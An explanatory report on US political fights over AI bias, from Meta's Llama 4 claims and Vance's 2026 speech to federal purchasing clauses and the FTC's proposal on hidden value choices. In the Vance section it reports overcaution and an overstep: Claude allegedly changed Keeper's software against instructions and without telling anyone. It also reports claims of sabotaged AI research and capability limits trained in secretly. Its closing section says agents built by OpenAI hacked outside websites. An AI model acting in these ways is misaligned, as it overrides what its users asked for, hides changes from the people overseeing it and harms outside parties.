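Meta responded to the conservative complaint without an embarrassing output prompting it to. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the text available on the internet. Meta said Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said the new model showed a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor, at a rate comparable to Grok's.

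Meta's diagnosis fits the later evidence that training text leans left. The company described the improvement as a property of the new model, which suggests a change in training, but it did not say what it had done or publish the test questions. Seven months later, Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's comparison of even-handedness. Meta's figures could still be right, because a model can refuse less often without helping both sides equally well.

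Meta had promised that Llama 4 would articulate both sides of contentious issues, and critics on the left objected to that goal. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, complained that the model brought up conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change a person's sexual orientation, as though it were one side of a legitimate debate.

Later that month, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation. Starbuck was known for campaigns that pressed companies such as Harley-Davidson and John Deere to drop their diversity programmes. He said Meta's chatbot had falsely told users that he took part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He had learned of the chatbot's claims in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealer posted a screenshot of them. After Starbuck sued, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised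 publicly and said the company was looking into the problem.

Language models often invent facts about people of every political persuasion. Starbuck's case alone can't establish whether a left-leaning model is more likely to falsely link a conservative activist to the Capitol attack. The settlement nonetheless treated the factual error as political by giving a campaigner for one side a say in the model's politics. In August 2025, Meta and Starbuck announced that he would advise the company on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI. They said in a joint statement that Meta had already made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias. They did not disclose what Meta paid, if anything, or which parts of training or testing Starbuck could influence. That October, Starbuck sued Google over false statements by its models.

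### Vance's speech of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Vance gave the complaint its most prominent platform since Trump's order. He spoke at Samford University in Birmingham, Alabama (Zimmermann, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*, 2026), mainly about the future of the Republican Party. According to PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026), the party's historic defeat in the midterms had hurt his own prospects, and he was weighing a run for president in 2028.

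webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of Vance's words on AI. He used "SI", for superintelligence, the term Trump had told federal agencies to use in September. He said that, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". Unless they were accountable to the American people, he said, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat" and every answer, and filter what people see. He said that while Americans worried about losing their jobs to robots in the future, "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech" now. He wanted Americans to ask of these machines, "who do they answer to?"

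Vance promised that no robot would take away Americans' right to speak freely. He also urged Congress to pass free-speech protections for the age of superintelligence, according to Semblen's digest of the coverage, *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*. In the reported remarks, he did not explain what such a law would require of a developer.

Vance gave one example, saying that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. The incident is hard to assess because he named neither the homeowner nor a source in the passage that webindia123 printed. It resembles complaints that had spread on X the week before. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) covers the best documented of these, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. Kozloski said that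 Claude had gone against his engineers' instructions while working on Keeper's software and added rules that made skin tone a protected field. In a test he shared, a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the software discarded both preferences. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had written preferences about looks had lost them this way. Kozloski also accused Claude of interfering with a model that estimated members' IQ, but he was still gathering evidence for that.

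Anthropic attributed the behaviour to excessive caution and denied sabotage. Keeper's evidence comes from its own audit, run with a Google model. A coding agent can also damage software by mistake. Other users' complaints had no political content. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, reportedly a former Anthropic contractor, who said Claude tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

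If Kozloski is right, Keeper had two separate problems with Claude. The first is a contested rule about whether software should sort people by skin colour, on which Democrats and Republicans might well disagree. The second is that Claude changed a customer's product against instructions and without telling anyone, which would be just as bad if it had deleted a preference for churchgoers. Anthropic could settle the first by changing its specification. The second is a failure of honesty and obedience, which alignment research centrally aims to prevent. Vance presented his example only as a matter of progressive values. If Anthropic responded by changing only Claude's position on race, the second and more dangerous problem would remain.

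Conservatives had already turned their attention to the people who write Claude's values. In October, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) introduced readers of the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, to the ethicists behind the constitution on which Anthropic trains Claude. Vance's unease also went beyond politics. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in a podcast interview he described a burial ceremony for a retired AI model as spiritually dark and called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Yet he had also argued against "excessive regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with making developers answer to the public for their models' worldview.

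Larry Ward, head of the technology firm Market Rithm, went further than Vance in *Biased Bots* (2026), an article from the Texas radio station WOAI. He said that AI "came to life during peak woke" and would stay woke until somebody rooted that out, because its programmers had instructed it to be so. But some base models lean left before anyone gives them instructions, so removing the instructions would not remove all of the left lean.

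Other prominent reactions were to the speech as a whole. Trump said Vance had done "a very good job", while the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro objected that the speech echoed Democratic economic priorities. By 3 December, Semblen had found coverage of the speech on five of the 13 right-leaning sites it follows and one of the 18 left-leaning ones.

Molloy (2026) argued in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, published in the New Republic, that Vance had made an exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". The public record supports the charge against Musk. He announced that he would correct Grok's political answers, and the corrections appeared in its prompts. Nobody has produced similar evidence about the heads of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. However, Molloy's point does not rebut the measurements showing that models lean left.

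### Complaints from Democrats and the left

One worry among Democrats is that federal pressure will push models to the right. In July 2025, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the heads of leading AI companies, urging them to resist Trump's order. He argued that the order would give them a financial incentive to make sure their chatbots said nothing to upset the administration. Even if no official demanded a conservative answer, a company with large government contracts could decide that it is safer to soften what its model says about the president.

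There is little evidence that this has happened. In the Washington Post's test, 11 months after the order, leading models still argued only for the left far more often than only for the right. If the pressure had an effect, it reduced a left lean without creating a right one. An average over many topics could still hide the kind of change Markey fears, since a model's answers about Trump might become more cautious while its answers on gun control stayed the same. Testers could look for that by asking successive versions of a model the same questions about presidents of both parties.

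The second worry is Grok itself. Six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI, alongside similar ones with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to the defence secretary to ask how xAI had won it. She cited Grok's antisemitic posts and record of misinformation, and asked whether Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government. Like Vance, the left objects that a few rich, unelected men can build their opinions into a tool that millions of people consult.

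### What voters of each party think

Republican voters were ready to believe Vance's charge before he made it. In a February 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 93% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, thought social media companies probably censored political views the companies disliked. The question was not about AI, but the suspicion could easily extend to chatbots, since some of the same companies now make them.

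Ordinary Republicans and Democrats differ less about AI than their politicians do. Pew reported in November 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. In a 2024 Pew survey, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

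The clearest partisan gap is in trust in the government. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president at the time, so some of that gap probably reflects who held power and could reverse with the next administration.

None of these questions was about who should decide what a model says about abortion, and the answers to general questions are a poor guide to people's views on that. A voter who wants safety rules may be thinking of bioweapons or stolen data, and may strongly oppose officials having any say over a chatbot's opinions. The figures suggest that neither the companies nor the government would be broadly trusted to decide, because most people doubt the companies and most Democrats doubted the government. All of the surveys predate the 2026 midterms and Vance's speech.

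### Quick edits and slower changes

Google first responded to the Gemini controversy by switching off a feature, and xAI first responded to the Grok controversy by deleting instructions. These were the fastest controls the companies had. They stopped the embarrassing output within hours or days but didn't change what the models had learned.

Outsiders know more about the quick, shallow fixes than about the slower changes that may have altered how a company trains values into a model. xAI could give the time of an unauthorised prompt edit almost to the minute, because a prompt is a short text with a recorded edit history. Meta reported that a strong political lean had become half as common in Llama 4, but it did not explain how. Google described six months of work on its image generator mostly as better testing. The companies' explanations were short public statements, without the data or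 methods that another laboratory would need to learn from the failures.

Google may be the exception to the pattern of shallow fixes. It had the most notorious "woke AI" scandal, but its models later came out as the most neutral in both Westwood's study and the Post's test. The scandal could have led Google to change its post-training or made it cautious about politics in general, or the neutrality could come from an earlier policy. Comparing Gemini versions from before and after February 2024 on the same political questions would help separate these explanations.

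## Federal purchasing rules on ideological neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" affects AI companies through what the government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14319, sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies may purchase. Companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else, and Trump concedes in the order that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how models work in the private market. (Executive Order 14365 and a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission deal with that wider market.)

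The order applies to vendors only through their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, turned it into instructions for agencies, and the agencies then wrote contract terms. The wording changed in the process, so a model that satisfies the order might not satisfy every contract based on it.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Under the order, agencies may buy only models built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

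Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" matters because much of the measured slant may come from training text that nobody chose for its politics. A developer that never tried to make its model progressive has not intentionally encoded that slant, even if the model gives mostly left-leaning answers. The model might still fail to be a neutral tool, depending on whether a model can "manipulate" its answers when nobody meant it to, which the order leaves open.

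The exception for judgments that users can readily see could matter even more, though it does not apply to the truth-seeking requirement. Trump instructed OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example through a system prompt, a specification or test results. On that reading, a company may keep a contested value in its model if it publishes that value.

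Trump's main justification for the order is that DEI is "an existential threat to reliable AI" because it puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. His definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs, discrimination, and the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Besides Gemini's altered popes and Vikings, he cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and another that asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

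The Gemini pictures support his argument well, since a Black George Washington is historically wrong, and the refusal is a clear case of unequal treatment. The nuclear example, however, is a bizarre moral judgment, not a factual error. Several of the listed concepts are also subjects of academic research, and a truthful model has to be able to explain what psychologists have found about unconscious bias and where they disagree. If an official counted any use of that concept as ideology, a vendor could satisfy the neutrality principle only by making its model less informative.

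### What a vendor must hand over

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, after the 20 November deadline. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers every language model that an agency buys, for any use, but not AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. For free open-source models, agencies need only make their own checks.

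Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough

The largest developers already publish most of this, so they need to do little more to meet the minimum. An agency that wants more assurance can request system prompts, a description of training that affects factual accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask what training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A reseller may have to disclose its own modifications. Where practicable, agencies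 should not demand model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or other sensitive technical data.

OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test, the method Anthropic had used in a test it published a month earlier. The memorandum gives vendors a commercial reason to run such tests, but it does not specify a test or a passing score, or say what counts as an ideological dogma. Agencies therefore have to decide for themselves whether a model complies. Their choice of test could determine the result, since Grok has looked even-handed on paired requests and heavily Republican on a forced-choice test.

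New solicitations had to include the requirements immediately. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. They were to amend existing contracts where practicable, and to do so before extending them. National security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations, are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where possible.

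Agencies are to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a vendor's contract for default if it refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then also pays to decommission the model. A single bad answer would not trigger these penalties, because the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

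### How the Energy Department applied the principles

On 8 May 2026, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers a clause to put in contracts and a letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which has the same title as OMB's memorandum. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department had not yet worked out how to apply the policy to research.

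The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order. It requires that the contractor's system not consistently favour or oppose a party, an ideology or a viewpoint, unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. This duty doesn't depend on intention, so a slant that a model picked up from internet text could violate it. The clause also has no exception for ideological judgments that the vendor has disclosed, so a company that openly publishes a contested value has a defence under the order but not under the clause.

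The ban on disfavouring a viewpoint, taken literally, also conflicts with the clause's requirement for factual accuracy. A model that accurately tells users vaccines do not cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. A sensible contracting officer would put accuracy first, but the clause does not rank the two requirements.

The vendor must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and supply a summary of the results on request. It must also check every year that the system still complies. It is unclear who designs the tests, because the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

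If the department reasonably determines that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can notify the vendor in writing and set a deadline for the vendor to correct the problem at its own expense. If the problem persists, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or end the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier, so it could affect a model's developer even if a different company sold the product to the department.

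### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) produced three versions of an AI clause in 2026. Many other agencies buy through GSA contracts, so its wording could apply to far more vendors than the Energy Department's.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure truthfulness and neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
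| Mention of DEI | Yes, as an example of dogma | No | No |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | At any time; GSA must reveal benchmarks if it acts on them | GSA keeps the right to test |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

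The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. It allowed the government to test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. The government did not have to show vendors the tests, so a company could have lost a contract without learning which answers counted against it.

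The draft also barred a model from refusing a government request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", a term unrelated to slant but more worrying for AI safety, though the draft did not require retraining. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, argued that this term targeted system prompts, safety filters and use restrictions, and linked it to the demand for "any lawful use" behind the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens more dangerous could count as a discretionary policy if no law requires it. But the draft also required vendors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use, so GSA did not regard all guardrails as obstacles.

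GSA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 3 April and published a revision on 17 June. The new version applied only to language models that process government data and exempted those embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. GSA also removed the ban on refusals. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the neutrality duty became stricter, because vendors would now have to "ensure" compliance rather than merely make commercial efforts. The revision also listed the ways ideology might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

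The proposed clause includes some procedural protections for vendors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA would have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a violation before charging decommissioning costs. It would also have to share enough information for the vendor to understand the finding. Vendors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

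GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026) reported in the FedScoop article *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything those models do. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude open models, whose publishers may have no relationship with the government and cannot take on its contract terms. A coalition of contractors wrote that companies in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

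The coalition had good evidence for its position. If developers such as Gab and xAI can't reliably give their own models the politics they want, a reseller can't promise that someone else's model will be neutral.

At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulation that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when answering factual questions. The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the main catalogue of contracts from which agencies order, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language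 of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

The final clause does not exempt agencies from the order or from M-26-04. An agency that buys through GSA may still need to add its own neutrality terms, and vendors could face the Energy Department's strict wording in one contract and GSA's milder wording in another.

### A worked case: a rule against demeaning stereotypes

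Suppose a vendor offers the Energy Department an office assistant and has published a specification instructing the model to avoid demeaning stereotypes about any group. The vendor must supply its use policy, a model card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. The specification is not on that list, but the department can read it online. The department can also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests.

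Many people would call the rule ordinary good manners, but an official who has read Trump's account of DEI, which mentions unconscious bias and racial representation, might call it ideology. The vendor doesn't have to prove otherwise under the order, because it has published the rule and users can presumably find it. The official could still object that a document on a company's website is not "readily accessible" to an employee using an office assistant, and neither the order nor the memorandum defines the phrase.

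Publishing the specification would not excuse false or evasive answers. If an employee asks for arrest rates by race and the model withholds the figures to avoid a stereotype, the model violates the truth-seeking principle. To comply with both the specification and the order, it would have to give the figures accurately and explain what they do and do not measure.

Under the Energy Department's clause, disclosure is no defence, and the contracting officer would look at the test results. A tester might ask for a joke about lazy young people and a matching one about lazy old people. A model that writes both or declines both treats the groups alike, but one that declines only the joke about old people does not. The specification covers "any group", so a model that follows it consistently should pass.

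A pair of requests about ideas would be harder, such as one for an essay arguing that stereotypes are often accurate and one for an essay arguing that they are mostly prejudice. The model might write the first essay less well because it has learned to avoid stereotypes, and a grader could reasonably call that a slant against a viewpoint. The vendor's compliance would then depend on how many pairs of each kind the test included. If the model failed, the vendor could first try adding a line to the department's system prompt, which would leave the model it sells to other customers unchanged.

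Under GSA's final clause, the government can run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". For example, an employee might ask for a job advertisement, and the model might add that the word "energetic" may discourage older applicants. Officials could disagree about whether this is an unrequested lecture about inclusion or useful advice about age discrimination. The government's view would prevail because it decides what the tests measure, and it can suspend the assistant at any time.

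### The case for the rules and the objections

The government's best argument is that buyers may choose what they buy. If an agency may reject a chatbot for being slow, it should arguably be able to reject one for lecturing its staff. Democrats made a similar assumption when they questioned the Pentagon's purchase of Grok. But the Constitution restricts the government's reasons for rejecting a supplier in ways that don't apply to private customers.

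A second argument is that public tools should not take sides. This is most persuasive when a chatbot speaks to citizens on the government's behalf. A taxpayer who asks a federal assistant about a disputed policy should not get one party's case. The argument is weaker for many internal uses. OMB acknowledges that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

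Critics' most common complaint is that the terms are undefined. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), a report on reactions to the final GSA clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that the government should test models for bias. But she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a company. The final clause dropped nearly all of the "unbiased AI principles," which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

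Vague terms also give officials discretion that they could abuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, said an administration with a political agenda could broadly interpret even the duty to be accurate and objective, though he thought the final clause left less room for this than the earlier drafts. Later administrations will have the same discretion, so a Democratic president could use the test for unsolicited ideological content against Grok as easily as a Republican one could use it against ChatGPT.

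Officials could reduce this danger without giving up the goal. GSA could publish a sample of its test questions, have people from both parties grade the answers, and tell a vendor which answers failed. It would have to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass the test. The June draft contained part of this solution, since it required GSA to reveal any benchmark it relied on to act against a vendor.

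Another objection is that the rules could change the models everyone uses. Training a separate version of a leading model for the government costs far more than writing a separate system prompt. If agencies object to a developer's training data or fine-tuning, the developer may change its one main model for everyone, including people who never voted for the administration. The public version can stay as it is if agencies accept a government-specific prompt. OMB seems open to this cheaper solution, since it lists customisable system instructions among the controls an agency may ask about.

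There is no clear sign that the rules have shifted public models, most of which still leaned left in the Washington Post's June 2026 test.

There is also no known case of enforcement on these grounds. Neither Will's articles nor the law firms' alerts on the GSA clause mention an agency that refused or ended a contract because a model violated the neutrality principle. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic began with a dispute over usage restrictions, not slant. However, an agency could have rejected a vendor without publicizing it, and companies may have changed their products to avoid a confrontation. M-26-04 already requires a process for collecting staff reports of violations, so agencies could help outsiders check by publishing the number of reports and what the vendors did about them.

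## Consumer-protection claims and state law

Consumer-protection law covers every chatbot offered to the public, while federal purchasing rules apply only to models the government buys. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed treating some hidden value choices as deception. The agency argues that companies have led customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains its model towards another goal is not selling what it advertised.

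President Trump had asked for such a statement in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which mainly targets state AI laws. He wrote that states were increasingly requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". He gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs. He also had the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

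The FTC released its proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July after a 2–0 vote, almost four months past the deadline. No Democrat took part, because Trump had dismissed both Democratic commissioners the year before.

### The promise the FTC infers from advertising

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. A company violates it by making a claim or leaving something out if that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comment on the proposal. Earlier AI cases were mostly about exaggerated claims of what a product could do. One concerned a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm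 Covington. The new proposal is about the goals a model pursues, which customers can't see by using it.

The FTC first has to identify a promise, so it quotes the companies' own marketing. According to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC argues that the companies present their products as giving the best answer possible within technical limits. The FTC then argues that customers believe this. According to the law firm Steptoe, it cites one developer's finding that people accept a model's output without further checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes from the marketing and this trust that customers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

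The 90% figure is weaker evidence than the FTC needs. It suggests that people rely on chatbots, so a hidden bias could do real harm. But it doesn't show what people think the developer trained the model to do, since someone might skip checking a recipe just because a mistake would matter little. The inferred promise is also much clearer for some questions than for others. A customer who asks how many abortions took place last year expects the true number, but one who asks whether abortion should be legal can't expect an accurate answer in the same sense. The FTC's account of accuracy does little to settle what the company promised the second customer.

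### Hidden goals, ordinary trade-offs and safety rules

Under the proposal, the FTC objects when a company deliberately steers a model towards goals that users did not ask for and would not expect, and does not tell them. A false answer alone does not break the law. The FTC's main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The motive does not affect whether customers were deceived. Other possible motives listed in Steptoe's summary are complying with a state law, responding to public pressure over politically sensitive outputs, and advancing the developer's own policy preferences.

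The theory covers only deliberate steering, so, much like Trump's purchasing order, it does not apply to a slant that a model picked up from its training text. The FTC could still pursue a company that advertised such a model as neutral when the company's own tests showed a slant, but that would be an ordinary false claim and would not require a new theory.

The FTC's example is about progressive values, but the same reasoning applies to conservative ones. xAI could defend the published instructions that pushed Grok's answers to the right in July 2025. It would have a harder time defending the older instructions that reached Grok through separate code, if it had put them there on purpose. A company that softened its model's answers about Trump to protect its government contracts, as Senator Markey feared, would also be responding to political pressure without telling its customers.

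According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC's proposal treats brevity, clarity and relevance as legitimate goals for a model alongside accuracy, and allows for users who want something untrue, such as a story. The proposal also does not treat hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, as deceptive in themselves. However, another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), points out that misrepresenting how often they happen could be deceptive.

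Most safety refusals should be easy to defend under this reasoning. A user who is refused help making a pathogen more dangerous can see that the model has withheld something, and few reasonable people would expect it to help. OpenAI and Anthropic also state such limits in their published policies.

Safety measures that users can't see are more exposed to consumer-protection claims than visible refusals are. A developer might remove dangerous biology from the training text, or train a model to do worse at a risky task without any notice in its answers. Anthropic, for example, has acknowledged limiting some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. A customer who pays for help with machine learning would probably expect the model's best effort, so the FTC's reasoning gives a company good cause to disclose such a limit. The reasoning would apply even though nobody chose the limit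 for political reasons. An official who wanted to protect safety work could add an explicit exception for measures against serious harm, but it would have to cover hidden measures as well as visible refusals.

Keeper's complaint about Claude shows how much an FTC case would depend on intent. Claude reportedly made skin tone a protected field in the matchmaking company's software. Keeper had asked for something else and wasn't told of the change, which is close to what the FTC describes. The FTC would have the start of a case if Anthropic had trained Claude to override such requests, but if Claude was merely overcautious, as Anthropic said, the failure looks more like a defect.

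### What a disclaimer would have to do

A company could avoid liability by clearly telling customers that it was "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", according to an FTC summary that the banking-compliance firm Compliance Alliance reposted in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The notice would have to be prominent and persistent. A sentence in the terms of service or a general warning that AI can make mistakes would not be enough.

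This is more demanding than Trump's purchasing order, for which a published specification may be enough. A federal contracting officer can be expected to read the specification, but most people who ask a chatbot about gun control will never open it. A company that relied on its specification would therefore also need to inform users directly, perhaps with a line beneath the answer linking to the relevant rule.

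Steptoe notes that the FTC gives relatively little guidance on what disclosure wording would be adequate. For a model that avoids demeaning stereotypes, "This assistant follows our values" would give users almost no information. "This assistant may leave out accurate information that reflects badly on a group" would be clear, but no company would want to print it, and it would be false if the model only declined to write insulting jokes. A developer with a long specification has dozens of such choices to disclose. If it displays them all, users will ignore them, as they ignore cookie notices.

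The law firm BCLP (2026) stresses that the FTC's proposal asks for disclosure and does not ban any set of values. Gab could still sell Arya as a chatbot with Christian values, and a progressive company could sell an openly progressive one. The proposal is hardest on companies that say their models are for everyone, because they have the most to lose from a label disclosing a bias.

### Support and objections

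The proposal drew opponents from across the political spectrum, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported in August. Even some of the friendlier comments included reservations. Bilal Sayyed of TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning think tank, wrote in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it goals materially different from those users expect. He thought several parts of the proposal rested on sound legal principles but others departed significantly from the FTC's usual approach. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish national-security think tank, agreed in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer-protection issue, but found the proposal's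 focus on intentional manipulation by companies too narrow.

Many critics attacked the idea that a model starts out accurate and becomes less so when somebody adds values. The law firm ZwillGen made the point in the title of its 2026 article, *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting*. Jean-Philippe Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gave the example of a face-recognition system that works well on white faces and badly on black ones until its developer fine-tunes it. Correcting that bias makes the system more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

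The face-recognition example refutes that sweeping version of the claim, but it does not refute the FTC's own central example. Some corrections for bias improve accuracy, while others reduce it, as Google's tuning of its image generator for variety did. The FTC could account for both by requiring evidence that a particular change made answers worse by the customer's own standard, instead of inferring this from the developer's motive.

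Critics also complain that the FTC has not identified a false advertisement. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes, which ended with Congress cutting back its powers. The comparison is more a warning about overreach than a legal argument. A more fundamental objection, which Free Press also raises, is that officials would be punishing companies for the viewpoints in their models' answers. Whether that objection would succeed depends on free-speech law, and a disclosure rule would probably be easier to defend than a ban.

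Tech Policy Press complained that the FTC repeatedly sensationalises the danger of companies indoctrinating users with progressive ideas. The FTC's examples are indeed one-sided. Ferguson, the agency's chairman, also said that the public's comments would help it write a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026). A regulator that announces such a purpose will struggle to persuade companies that it would act against a right-leaning chatbot as readily as a left-leaning one.

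Public comments on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version since. BCLP calls a policy statement the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, and even after adopting one, the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so it seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can fine the company for breaking it. An order about a model's values could give the agency a long-term role in supervising those values, which may worry a developer more than a fine.

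### The investigation of September 2026

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The reported subject of the investigation differs from that of the July proposal. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that a senior official said the agency was looking for dangers to consumers, and that the investigation was the first official US regulatory action to examine rogue AI agents. Agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), the Associated Press also linked the investigation to agents that had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites.

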